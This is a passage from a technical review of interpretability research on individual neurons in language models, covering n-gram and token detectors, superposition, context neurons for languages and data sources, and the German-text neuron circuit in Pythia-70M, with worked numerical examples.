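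Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the three neurons are just part of an arbitrary direction in which the layer represents the pair. They mixed all the activations in a layer at random and trained probes on single numbers from the result. The best 50 real neurons predicted the compound words better than the best 50 random mixtures, so the representation lines up with neurons to some extent. Typically one to five neurons stood out, followed by a long tail of weaker ones.

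### Why n-grams can share neurons

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features that share neurons. In alternating interference, only one of two features is present, and the model has to determine which. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the model has to distinguish their combined signal from a strong instance of one feature. A nonlinear function such as GeLU can handle alternating interference fairly easily by cutting off weak activations, but simultaneous interference is much harder to handle.

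If two features occur independently, each at one position in a thousand, exactly one of them is present at about one position in 500, and both are present at only one in a million. Rare features therefore seldom cause the harder kind of interference, which requires both to be present. N-grams of the same length, such as "social security" and "prime factors", never cause it, because only one can end at a given position.

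An n-gram is also either present or absent, and a neuron can detect one like "social security" from just the last two tokens. Detecting that a text is in French requires combining many small clues, so a neuron for French will often have intermediate activations. These are harder to distinguish from the interference of other features, which is one reason Gurnee and colleagues expected features of whole texts to have their own neurons.

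### Large weights and negative biases

Sharing should leave a trace in the weights. A neuron needs a negative bias to stay inactive on partial matches, and large input weights to rise clearly above zero on full ones. Gurnee and colleagues show this in a simplified model where *n* mutually exclusive features share two dimensions. The features lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius α, and one ReLU neuron per feature has to output 1 when its feature is present and 0 when another is. The neuron's input weights have length α too. Its input before the bias is α² for its own feature and α² cos(2π/n) for the nearest neighbours, so the bias *b* has to satisfy

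$$\alpha^2 + b = 1, \qquad \alpha^2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) + b = 0$$

and subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = 1-\alpha^2$$

With four features, α is 1 and the bias is 0. With eight, they are about 1.85 and −2.41, and with sixteen, about 3.62 and −12.1. The product of the bias and the length of the input weights falls from 0 to about −4.5 and then −44. (The formula Gurnee and colleagues print for this product is the formula for the bias alone, but the bias follows the same trend.) In the Pythia models, the product differs sharply between the early layers and the rest, in the direction the simplified model predicts. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses far more superposition than the others.

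They call this evidence suggestive because the simplified model has as many neurons as features, so its features share the dimensions of the residual stream rather than neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) further complicates the evidence. It compared models trained from different random seeds and called a neuron universal if the other models had neurons with closely matching activations. Between 1% and 5% of neurons qualified. These neurons typically have larger weights and more negative biases than others in the same layer, yet they activate rarely and strongly, as monosemantic neurons would be expected to. Large weights and a negative bias therefore do not show whether a neuron is dedicated to one rare trigger or shared among many.

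### Dedicated or shared

One study found dedicated neurons in OPT, which uses ReLU, and the other found shared ones in Pythia, which uses GeLU. The activation function might explain this difference, but ReLU seems neither necessary nor sufficient for dedicated neurons. GPT-2 also uses GeLU, yet the most common universal neurons that Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found there are active almost exactly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most of these are in the first two layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons raises the loss considerably, and that those in the first layer have a disproportionate effect on the output. OPT-350M uses ReLU like the rest of its family, but it has no dead neurons (neurons that are never active), and its neurons are not limited to a few n-grams each. It applies normalization after each attention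 and MLP block, where the other OPT models apply it before.

Model size is a more plausible explanation, at least for OPT, where larger models have more token detectors. The compound-word study used Pythia models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so it could not have revealed a change like the jump in trigram detectors at 30 billion. Among these Pythia models, size made little difference to how many neurons a probe needed for compound words.

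Much of the contrast probably comes from the selection criteria. Voita and colleagues kept only neurons with a handful of triggers, so a neuron that represents a hundred n-grams could not appear among their 5,351 detectors. Gurnee and colleagues kept the neurons that best separated a given pair from its near neighbours, even if those neurons also responded to other things. The first study also looked for neurons that detect tokens, while the second looked for neurons that detect n-grams. N-grams far outnumber tokens, so a model can have neurons for some of its tokens without having enough for its n-grams. Both findings could hold in the same model, and applying both procedures to one model would show whether they do.

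Two observations complicate this reconciliation. In some layers of OPT-66B, more than 70% of neurons were never active in over 20 million tokens of text. It is odd that so many are idle if neurons are scarce enough to make sharing worthwhile, although some may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in that text. Word neurons in GPT-2 also often have near-duplicates with similar activations but different weights. One explanation from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues is that these neurons share a frequent trigger but have different rarer ones. If so, some neurons that look dedicated are shared, and testing them on more text would reveal this, as it did for neuron 111.

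### Newer models

Most recent language models use gated activation functions. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, and it multiplies the output of one by a nonlinear function of the output of the other. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in 12 such models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In the early and middle layers, the output weights tend to point in the same direction as the input weights, which means that many neurons strengthen the signal they detect. Neurons that weaken the signal they detect appear mostly in the last few layers. This is roughly the reverse of what Voita and colleagues found in OPT, where early detectors weaken the signal of the tokens that activate them.

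Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models differ a good deal from older ones internally, but the comparison is indirect. They compared neurons' input weights with their output weights, while Voita and colleagues compared output weights with the tokens that activate a neuron, and a neuron can show one of these relationships without the other. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the neurons whose output weights most strongly oppose their input weights are active on a large share of text, so they can't be detectors of single words. Counting detectors in gated models by the 95% criteria would be a more direct test.

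Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, revisited the key-value view with current benchmarks and found MLP neurons about as interpretable as autoencoder features. They also found almost no dead neurons in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, in contrast to OPT-66B. But they counted a neuron as alive if it had a positive activation even once, and by that standard all the neurons in a randomly initialised transformer were alive too, so we can't infer much from this result about whether the neurons are specialised.

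Descriptions of individual neurons in larger models still often name a single token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists a neuron whose label is the token "podem" in certain contexts. "Podem" is Portuguese for "they can", a plural verb form. But the neuron is also active on the noun in English phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", where it is part of a circuit that determines whether the next word is "have" or "has". The neuron may well respond to plurals in general, and "podem" may only be the clearest example.

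A neuron can also look polysemantic because a word has several meanings. A token detector for "bank" is active in texts about rivers and in texts about money, though it has only one trigger. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that this effect distorts measures of superposition. Polysemy cannot explain neuron 111, since "prime factors" and "International Coven" share no word. The same study found that under 1% of MLP neurons in every layer of GPT-2, BERT and ELECTRA respond very differently to different senses of a word. The highest figure, 1.8%, comes from the first layer of Pythia-1B, where neurons receive only the current token and so cannot tell its senses apart. Differences in written form, such as capitals or plural endings, are a more likely cause there, and they may also explain some of the sense-selective neurons in the other models.

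## Neurons that detect the kind of text

A property such as being in French lasts for hundreds of tokens, unlike an n-gram. It occurs alongside every n-gram in the passage, so it would often interfere with other features that shared its neuron. It also helps with almost every prediction. Gurnee and colleagues therefore guessed that each such feature would be worth a whole neuron. Using probes, they found neurons in Pythia that seem to match this guess, including one for French, one for the programming language Go and one for US patents.

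### French, Go and patents

The probes used three collections of text, each with nine classes. The first contains 28,084 passages of European Parliament proceedings in nine languages. The second contains 5,397 program files from GitHub in nine programming languages. The third contains 8,413 passages from nine of the Pile's sources, such as PubMed abstracts and patents. About one passage in nine belongs to any given class, so a probe that always answers "French" has an F1 of only 0.2.

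Gurnee and colleagues tried to remove some obvious shortcuts. They took a random stretch of each parliamentary document, because the opening may reveal which country the speaker comes from. In the code files they ignored the first 50 tokens, which often contain a licence. The probes still did worst on HTML and XML, probably because those files contain a lot of ordinary prose.

They also worried that the parliamentary passages are too similar in style and topic. This similarity has an advantage, because a probe can hardly use topic to tell French from German if the speeches in both languages cover the same topics. But the collection contains no French novels or recipes, so a high score on it does not show that a neuron responds to French in general.

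### Averages and single tokens

Gurnee and colleagues didn't know in advance which French tokens a French neuron would respond to, and a probe on randomly chosen tokens might have missed those tokens. They therefore averaged each neuron's activation over all tokens of a passage and trained the probes on these averages. But an average doesn't show which tokens a neuron responds to. If a quarter of the tokens are nouns, a neuron with an activation of 4 on nouns and 0 elsewhere has the same average as one with an activation of 1 on every token.

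After the probes picked out a neuron, the researchers applied the fixed-token test to each token in the vocabulary. One neuron in Pythia-1B is active on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other languages. They call it 1B.L6.N3108, which means neuron 3108 in layer 6, counting layers from zero.

Gurnee and colleagues propose that one role of context neurons is to resolve ambiguity about the next token. For example, Go programmers often write "return nil" where Python programmers would write "return None", so detecting the language helps a model predict the token after "return".

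Most of the context neurons the researchers found are in the middle layers. A model could in principle use the neurons that detect the Pile's sources to tell whether a text comes from its training distribution or from a test. The researchers call this a minimal precursor of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

### Ablation in small and large models

To test whether the models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed one neuron at zero on all tokens and measured the loss. The loss rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed in others. Zero is a reasonable value because it is close to a context neuron's average activation outside its context.

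Ablating a single neuron had a much larger effect in the smaller model. In Pythia-70M, which has 12,288 neurons, it raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 524,288 neurons, it raised the loss by only 0.2%.

The effect is 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons, but two measurements don't establish a rule, and they may concern different kinds of context. Gurnee and colleagues do not name the context for the 0.2% figure, but their additional examples are language neurons in the 70M model and data-source neurons in the 6.9B model. Knowing that a text is a patent may help a model less than knowing that it is in French.

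If the decline is real, there are at least two possible explanations. Other neurons in the larger model may make up for the missing one, as the two French features in Gemma 2 2B did for each other. The larger model may also split a broad feature into narrower ones. For text in capitals, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. But the trend isn't uniform, since some contextual features get a dedicated neuron only in models above a certain size. The 0.2% therefore means that little depends on that one neuron, but it doesn't measure how much the larger model uses the context overall.

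### Comments, names and rare triggers

Many of the code neurons are inactive in comments, the notes that programmers write for human readers. The French neuron is active on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France, even when the text is not in French. Gurnee and colleagues regard these exceptions as support for the general rule that the neurons detect the kind of text.

The first exception fits a context neuron if the context is the text around the current position rather than the whole file. A comment in a Go file is usually English prose, and knowing Go does little to help predict it. The French names are harder to explain because they show that the token itself affects the neuron, so in the 2×2 test, the cell for the token outside the context would not be close to zero. The neuron may track where French spelling or vocabulary is likely to come next, which could include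 the middle of a French surname. Comparing its activation on French names that the English text continues in different ways would help test this.

A neuron may also respond to something so rare that researchers can miss it. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detects the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95. But when they counted its activations over all the text, fewer than half were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Probing had not revealed this because the negative examples were mostly random tokens, few of which came from headings.

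Averages can easily hide rare triggers. If a French neuron had an activation of 5 on a chemical term that makes up one in 100,000 English tokens, its average over English text would rise by only 0.00005. The term might never occur in parliamentary proceedings. The researchers recommend looking at a neuron's strongest activations in kinds of text unlikely to contain much French. Even then, they consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds only to French, partly because this would first require defining what counts as French.

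### How a neuron can receive a summary of the text

None of this explains how the neuron gets the information that a text is French. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) describes a mechanism for the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where neurons can depend on context, unlike those in Pythia's first layer.

A head's attention weights sum to 1, and each weight depends on both the position and the token there. Gibson approximates the two influences as separate factors:

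$$\text{attention}_i \approx \frac{\text{pos}_i \, c(x_i)}{\sum_j \text{pos}_j \, c(x_j)}$$

Here $\text{pos}_i$ is the weight that position *i* would have if all tokens were identical, and $c(x_i)$ is larger for tokens that the head favours. The approximation typically places about 5% of the attention on different positions than the true weights do.

Some first-layer heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and others attend almost equally to the whole text. A third group falls between these extremes, with attention weights that decline slowly with distance. Gibson combined six heads from this third group, numbered 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

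The denominator is the difficult part because it depends on every token so far, so one token could change the effect of all the others. But in a head that spreads its attention widely, no single token affects the denominator much. If the tokens were independent random draws, the denominator's variance would be proportional to the sum of the squared position weights. For weights spread evenly over 100 positions, this sum is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so the denominator's standard deviation is a tenth of that of a single $c(x_i)$. For weights split evenly over four positions, the sum is 0.25 and the ratio is a half.

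Real tokens are not independent draws, so Gibson also measured the denominators on 1,000 web texts. They clustered around a typical value, though less tightly in heads 0, 6 and 8, which favour very common words such as "the" to varying degrees. He therefore treats each denominator as a constant, which he measures once on a single calibration text. He also replaces the six heads' similar position weights by one shared set. The six heads together then add approximately

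$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i \times \text{contribution}(x_i)$$

to a neuron's input. The contribution of a token combines how strongly each head favours it, what the head writes to the stream for it, and the neuron's input weights. Apart from the denominators, all of this comes from the weights of the model. One can therefore list the tokens that raise or lower a neuron's input without running the model on a large body of text.

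These quantities still depend on the current position and token. Gibson fixes the position at the middle of the model's context window and the token at "the", which amounts to a fixed-token test.

### British and American English

Gibson looked for neurons that had at least 20 tokens with large positive or negative contributions, and set the threshold for "large" so that at least 100 neurons qualified. These neurons' token lists usually had an obvious theme, such as astronomy, religion or computer code.

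Neuron 704 seems to separate Commonwealth from American English. The tokens that raise its input most include "favour", "centre", "behaviour" and "whilst", and those that lower it most include "favor", "center", "behavior" and "gotten". Fragments such as "recogn" and "emphas" also raise it. GPT-2 has a single token for "recognize", so "recogn" probably occurs mostly in British spellings such as "recognise". The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons for contexts absent from that text.

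But the lists mix spelling with subject matter. "London", "BBC" and "NHS" raise the input, while "Texas", "baseball" and "GOP" lower it. "Dublin" raises it too, although Ireland is not in the Commonwealth. An American newspaper article about London might therefore activate the neuron despite its American spelling.

For example, suppose the position weights in a short sentence are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, so that later tokens count for more in the sum.

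| Position weight | First text | Contribution | Second text | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | MPs | 3 | Voters | 0 |
| 0.15 | in | 0 | in | 0 |
| 0.20 | London | 4 | Texas | −4 |
| 0.25 | favour | 5 | favor | −5 |
| 0.30 | the | 0 | the | 0 |

The first text gives 0.10 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.35, and the second gives −0.80 − 1.25 = −2.05. If the neuron's other inputs add up to −1, the totals are 1.35 and −3.05. GeLU turns these into about 1.23 and almost zero.

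Changing only "favour" to "favor" in the first text lowers its sum to −0.15, and the neuron becomes inactive. Swapping "London" and "favour" lowers the sum only from 2.35 to 2.30, even though the text is no longer grammatical. In GPT-2, the weights cover far more tokens, so a single word would usually matter less.

### How accurate the sum is

To check the approximation, Gibson ran the model and measured what the six heads added to each neuron's input, again with "the" as the current token. Across the selected neurons, the median correlation between the approximate and true values was 0.9485 on 1,000 web texts, and the median fraction of unexplained variance was 0.1426.

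With a correlation of 0.9485, the best rescaling and shift of the approximation would leave only about 0.10 of the variance unexplained. The remaining 0.04 or so probably comes from values that are consistently too high, too low or wrongly scaled. These errors matter little for identifying a neuron's theme, but more for predicting exactly when the neuron activates.

The errors are larger in texts with an unusual proportion of very common words. On the Bible, the sum consistently underestimates the input to a neuron that detects religious text. Program code also produces unusual denominators in two of the six heads. Gibson suggests using a calibration text from the same domain, or different constants for different groups of texts.

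The analysis does not apply directly to Pythia. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, while Pythia rotates the queries and keys (the vectors from which a head computes its attention) by an angle that depends on position. A head's preference for one token over another may therefore change with their positions, so a token may have no single contribution. Gibson took a preliminary look at Pythia and could not rule this out. The German neuron in Pythia-70M, L3N669, may still receive a similar sum, but it is in a later layer and could also use n-grams that earlier neurons have detected.

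### Comparison with a unigram classifier

The sum resembles a classic way to classify texts by counting single words. Let C be the class of British texts. If the tokens are independent within each class, then

$$\log\frac{P(C\mid x)}{P(\bar C\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(C)}{P(\bar C)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid C)}{P(x_i\mid \bar C)}$$

where *x* is the text and a bar means "not". Suppose that "colour" makes up 64 of every million tokens in British texts and 2 of every million in other texts. The ratio is 32, so with logarithms to base 2 each "colour" adds 5 bits in favour of British. A word that is equally common in both classes adds nothing. As in Gibson's sum, each token adds a fixed amount and word order is irrelevant, apart from the position weights. The neuron's bias plays a part similar to that of the first term.

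The main difference is that the classifier adds up evidence, while attention averages it. If each token provides an average of 0.1 bits of evidence that the text is British, the classifier has 10 bits after 100 tokens and 100 bits after 1,000. An attention average stays near 0.1, because its weights sum to 1 however long the text is. A single "colour" among neutral words adds 5 bits to the classifier's total in a text of any length, but contributes 0.5 to an even average over 10 tokens and only 0.01 over 500. The neuron's input therefore measures how British the recent words are on average, rather than how likely the text is to be British.

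Attention that declines with distance may help next-token prediction. When a text switches from French to English, it gradually gives the French part less weight, while a classifier that weights all tokens equally still counts that part in full.

Training also doesn't directly push a token's contribution to equal its log-likelihood ratio. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the next token, and all the neurons in the layer share the same six heads. Unlike the classifier's ratios, the contributions also depend on the current token. Plotting the contributions to neuron 704 against log-likelihood ratios from British and American texts would show how closely the two match.

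### Language neurons in larger models

In models trained on many languages, researchers usually look for whole sets of language neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common approach, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each neuron, researchers measure how often its activation is positive in each language, rescale these frequencies to sum to 1, and compute their entropy. Low entropy means the neuron is active mainly in one or a few languages. With seven languages, a neuron that is positive on 40% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the others has an entropy of about 0.62 nats, compared with the maximum of 1.95 for a neuron that is positive equally often in all seven.

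This score ignores how large the activations are. A neuron that is always near 3 in French and near 1 in the other languages is positive everywhere, so its entropy is at the maximum. The 2026 method instead measures how much the full distributions of activations overlap for each pair of languages. It selects a neuron if one language, or a small group, has little overlap with the rest. It also counts negative values, even though the SiLU function in these models never goes below about −0.28.

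In Llama-3.1-8B, this procedure selected 2,972 neurons, each for a single language, which is well under 1% of the total. Replacing the activations of the English neurons with their averages over the other languages raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47. Doing the same to the English neurons selected by two entropy-based methods had no measurable effect. So a large model can depend heavily on a set of language neurons, even if each of them matters little by itself.

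Chinese was an exception, since its single-language neurons had almost no effect. Most neurons for Chinese also belonged to other languages, especially Japanese. Ablating a set of 232 Chinese–Japanese neurons raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* attributes the overlap to the characters the two languages share.

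Given that explanation, these may not be context neurons. Both procedures pool activations on all tokens of a language without comparing the same token in different contexts. By entropy alone, a neuron that detects the French word "les" would look like a French neuron. The overlap method would probably exclude it, because it is inactive on most French tokens, but could still select a neuron that responds to hundreds of French words regardless of context. Inserting single Chinese characters into English text would show whether the Chinese–Japanese neurons respond to the characters themselves.

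Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, raise the related objection that a neuron can respond more strongly to a language without being important for it, so they select neurons by the effect of intervening on them. In English, Chinese and Vietnamese, masking the neurons for one language harmed performance most in that language but also did some harm in the others.

Language and subject matter can also be hard to separate, as with neuron 704 and the French neuron that responds to French names. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) looked for language neurons and culture neurons in four models and found the two sets largely separable, with some overlap. Both were concentrated in the upper layers, and languages with less training data, such as Danish and Persian, had more of them than English. This difference in counts may depend on the selection method, because entropy-based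 methods missed the English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

*Language Arithmetics* (2025) also reports that language neurons are mostly in deeper layers. Switching off the neurons for the input language and switching on those for another could change the language of the output. When the dominant language was suppressed, models switched to the next most probable one. Neurons with this effect may determine the language of the next words rather than detect the language of the previous ones. The middle-layer neurons in Pythia are more likely to be detectors, but their position in the model is not conclusive evidence.

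Controlling which language a model writes in has not reliably made it better at other languages. According to *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026), Mondal and colleagues got inconsistent gains when they replaced the activations of language neurons or retrained only selected neurons.

### Recurrence across random seeds

A French neuron that appeared in only one training run might be an accident of the starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues searched for universal neurons, which recur across runs, in five runs each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. For each neuron in one run, they found its best correlation with any neuron in each of the other runs over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

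In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The proportion was about the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Some of the universal neurons detect context. One is active only in medical text, and others respond to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Another 30 prefer particular sources in the Pile, and many of these are always active on non-English text. Some context detection therefore recurs across seeds, although a neuron for all non-English text differs from one for German.

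The method can easily miss neurons for rare contexts. Suppose two neurons from different runs both have an activation of 2 throughout German text, with small independent fluctuations on all text that have a standard deviation of 0.1. If one token in ten is German, their correlation is about 0.97. If one in a thousand is German, it falls to about 0.29, because the fluctuations on other text account for most of the variance. The pair would then fail the threshold even though both neurons detect German perfectly. Comparing activations on equal amounts of German and English text would avoid this problem.

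*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* followed five GPT-2 Small models through training with a similar measure. On average, 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. These results do not separate context neurons from other kinds, and the first checkpoint is already a quarter of the way through training. The additional seeds in *PolyPythias* could be used to test this more directly, by searching for a German neuron in each run at much earlier steps.

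## A German-text neuron and the word sequences that depend on it

Researchers have traced the effects of the German neuron in Pythia-70M further through the model than those of any other context neuron. Quirke and colleagues traced part of its effect to particular three-token sequences, which the fully trained model predicts much worse without the neuron's signal that the text is German. They call this arrangement the contextual n-gram circuit, where a circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out some computation.

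The neuron, L3N669, is in layer 3, the fourth of six layers because numbering starts at zero. Since attention and the MLP run in parallel in Pythia, only layers 4 and 5 can use its output.

### Finding the neuron

Quirke and colleagues took 2,000 German and 2,000 English examples from the European Parliament proceedings in the Pile. For each neuron in the model, they collected 10,000 activations on text in each language. They trained a probe on a random 16,000 of these 20,000 values and tested it on the other 4,000. The probe was a logistic regression on a single number, the activation *a*:

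$$P(\text{German}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wa+b)}}$$

Training fits *w* and *b*, and the probe predicts "German" when its output is above 0.5. If *w* is positive, this happens when *a* is above −b/w. For example, if *w* = 4 and *b* = −6, the threshold for *a* is 1.5.

L3N669 had the highest F1 score of any neuron, 0.97, while always answering "German" would score 0.67. If precision and recall were both 0.97, the probe would miss about 60 of 2,000 German test values and mistake about 60 of 2,000 English ones for German. Each value comes from a single token rather than a passage average, so a neuron that responded only to German nouns could not score this well.

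The score does not rule out two other explanations. The neuron might also be active on Dutch or Swedish, since German was compared only with English. Or it might respond to many typically German tokens regardless of the preceding text. Ruling that out requires testing the same token after different text.

A small public repository, *llm-context-neurons* by wesg52, makes it easy to repeat this first step, the search for context neurons. It contains parliamentary text in many languages and a script that lists the ten most predictive neurons for each language in any Pythia model. The repository covers only this step, and it is not an independent replication, since its README cites the 2023 probing study as the owner's own work.

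### The cost of ablation

To test whether the model uses L3N669, Quirke and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at its average over English text. In the fully trained model, this raised the loss on German text by over 10%.

If the loss rises by a fraction *r*, a probability *p* becomes $p^{1+r}$. If the correct token typically has a probability of 0.10, a 10% increase in loss lowers it to about 0.079. The drop is small, but it is the average effect of a single neuron over all German text. The 10% increase is close to the 8% increase on French that Gurnee and colleagues measured in a model of the same size, although they fixed their neuron at zero.

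Few other neurons affected the loss as much. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point during training, but ablating most of them individually had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. A neuron can therefore detect German well without the model's predictions depending on it.

Part of the 10% may have a cause other than missing information. Later layers rarely receive German words together with an English-like value of L3N669 in training, so they may process the combination poorly. This is less of a concern than it would be with an arbitrary constant, because the English average is a value that the neuron takes in real text.

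### Direct and indirect effects

The neuron can affect a prediction in two ways. Its direct effect reaches the token scores through the residual stream without passing through layers 4 and 5. Its indirect effect comes from changing what the attention heads and neurons in those layers compute, since those layers also read the stream.

To separate the two, Quirke and colleagues used a method from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). The method stores the outputs of some components in one run of the model and patches (inserts) them into another.

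For the direct effect:

1. Run the model normally on the German text and store the outputs of layers 4 and 5.
2. Run it again with L3N669 fixed at its English average, but patch the stored outputs into layers 4 and 5.

In the second run, the later layers have exactly the same outputs as they did with the neuron intact, so any change in the loss must come from what the neuron itself adds to the residual stream.

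For the indirect effect:

1. Run the model with L3N669 fixed at its English average and store the outputs of layers 4 and 5.
2. Run it again with the neuron intact, but patch the stored outputs into layers 4 and 5.

Now the neuron's own addition is normal, while the later layers produce what they would without the German signal.

An artificial example with only two possible next tokens shows how the results relate. The wrong token has a score of 0. The correct token gets 1 from the neuron directly, 3 from later layers that respond to the neuron, and −1 from everything else, for a total of 3. Its probability is then $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.95.

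| Neuron's own addition | Outputs of later layers | Score | Probability | Loss in bits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | From the intact run | 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 | none |
| Ablated | From the intact run | 2 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.11 (direct) |
| Intact | From the ablated run | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 (indirect) |
| Ablated | From the ablated run | −1 | 0.27 | 1.89 | 1.82 (total) |

The changes in the score add up: −1 and −3 make −4. The increases in the loss do not, since 0.11 and 0.93 make 1.04, far less than 1.82. The loss curve is flat where the model is confident and gets steeper as the correct token becomes less likely, so a second setback costs more than the first. Direct and indirect losses are therefore not shares of a total, and it would be wrong to report them as percentages that sum to 100. (In a real transformer, even the scores add up only approximately, because the model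 rescales the stream before it computes them.)

Quirke and colleagues found large increases from both effects in the trained model on ordinary German text. So L3N669 contributes to predictions by itself, and the later layers also depend on it.

Later layers can also make up for an ablation, so the sign of the indirect effect matters. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family while it completed factual statements. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and the late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, if an ablation directly lowered a score by 2, later layers would add back about 1.4, leaving a net drop of about 0.6.

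In such a case, the indirect effect works against the direct one, so the total effect of an ablation understates how much the intact component contributes. With L3N669, the indirect effect raised the loss, so any compensation was smaller than the harm. Pythia-70M also has only two later layers that could compensate, compared with the nine that follow the layer where McGrath and colleagues saw the clearest response.

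The indirect effect does not show which later components are responsible. An attention head in layer 4 or 5 can carry L3N669's output from earlier words to the current position, while the direct effect involves only the neuron's activation at the current position. Quirke and colleagues credit neurons in the later MLPs with recognizing German n-grams, though they add that individual n-grams do not correspond to individual neurons. Patching only the outputs of the two later MLPs could separate their effect from that of attention.

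### A direct boost to frequent German tokens

Direct logit attribution describes which tokens the direct path favours. "Logit" is another word for a token's score. The model computes the scores by multiplying the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one column $u_v$ for each token *v* in the vocabulary. A neuron's attribution for a token is the product of that column and the neuron's output weights:

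$$\text{DLA}(v) = w^{\text{out}} \cdot u_v$$

Multiplying a token's attribution by the neuron's activation gives what the neuron adds to the token's score, apart from the final rescaling. Suppose a neuron has output weights (0, 2), and the columns are (0.1, 0.5) for "und" and (0.4, 0) for "the". The attributions are then 1 for "und" and 0 for "the". At an activation of 0.84, the neuron adds 0.84 to the score of "und" and nothing to that of "the", which multiplies the odds of "und" against "the" by $e^{0.84}$, or about 2.3.

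Quirke and colleagues listed the 200 most frequent tokens containing at least one letter in the parliamentary text for each language, German and English. After they removed tokens that appeared on both lists, 188 remained for each language. The average attribution of L3N669 was close to zero for the English tokens and strongly positive for the German ones.

The comparison between the lists is essential, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A positive average for German tokens would mean nothing if English tokens had the same average. (For the same reason, McGrath and colleagues subtract the vocabulary's average score from each score before they measure an effect.)

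Attributions depend only on the weights, so the activation scales all the boosts together without changing their relative sizes. Along the direct path, L3N669 can therefore make German words more likely in general, but it cannot favour one word after "Damen und" and a different one after "das ist". This effect is a unigram correction. An ideal correction would add the natural logarithm of the ratio between a token's frequency in German and its frequency in all text, which is about 3.0 for a token that is 20 times as frequent in German.

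Boosting frequent tokens can raise the loss at some positions. If the next token is a rare fragment of a German word and receives no boost, its probability falls as that of "und" and "der" rises. The direct effect lowers the loss on German text as a whole, but other parts of the model have to boost the rare continuations.

### Trigrams that depend on the neuron

Quirke and colleagues searched German text for places where ablating L3N669 greatly increased the loss through its indirect effect. They kept only trigrams that the intact model predicted well and for which ablation caused a large total increase in loss, with the indirect increase larger than the direct one. This left 189 trigrams for the main measurements.

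The German phrase "Damen und Herren" (ladies and gentlemen) illustrates the idea, although it is not an example from the study. Suppose each word is a single token. A model that knows the phrase gives "Herren" a high probability after "Damen und". The trigram depends on the context neuron if this probability drops sharply when the neuron is fixed at its average activation on English text and the input stays the same.

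For the 189 selected trigrams, the ablation raised the loss by more than 100% of its normal value, and the increase came mainly through the later layers. If the loss exactly doubles, then

$$-\log p' = 2 \times (-\log p) = -\log p^2$$

so the new probability is the square of the old one. A trigram that the model completed with probability 0.6 now gets 0.36, and one with probability 0.9 gets 0.81.

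This percentage cannot be compared directly with the 10% for German text in general, because the selected trigrams have a low loss to begin with. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.15 bits, so doubling it adds 0.15 bits. At a probability of 0.10, the loss is about 3.3 bits, so a 10% increase adds 0.33 bits, more than twice as much.

The squares also show that the dependence may be partial. In an earlier abstract, Quirke and colleagues say the neuron's role is to "unlock" contextual n-grams, and both versions state that the later neurons activate only if the German neuron is active. But a probability of 0.36 is still far higher than "Herren" would get from a model that didn't recognise the phrase. The loss measurements fit the weaker claim that the model recognises a trigram mainly when L3N669 is active, unless the increase for that trigram is far above 100%. The rest of the prediction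 could come from other neurons that carry information about the language, or from later components that recognise the first two tokens without that information.

The selection of the trigrams also limits what the result shows. Quirke and colleagues kept only trigrams for which the indirect increase was larger than the direct one, so the final set was almost bound to show that pattern. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked n-grams for which the neuron matters and make no claim about n-grams in general. The result shows that such trigrams exist and that the model predicts them considerably worse when one neuron changes. Estimating how common they are among all German trigrams would take a random sample of frequent trigrams, including those that the ablation leaves unharmed.

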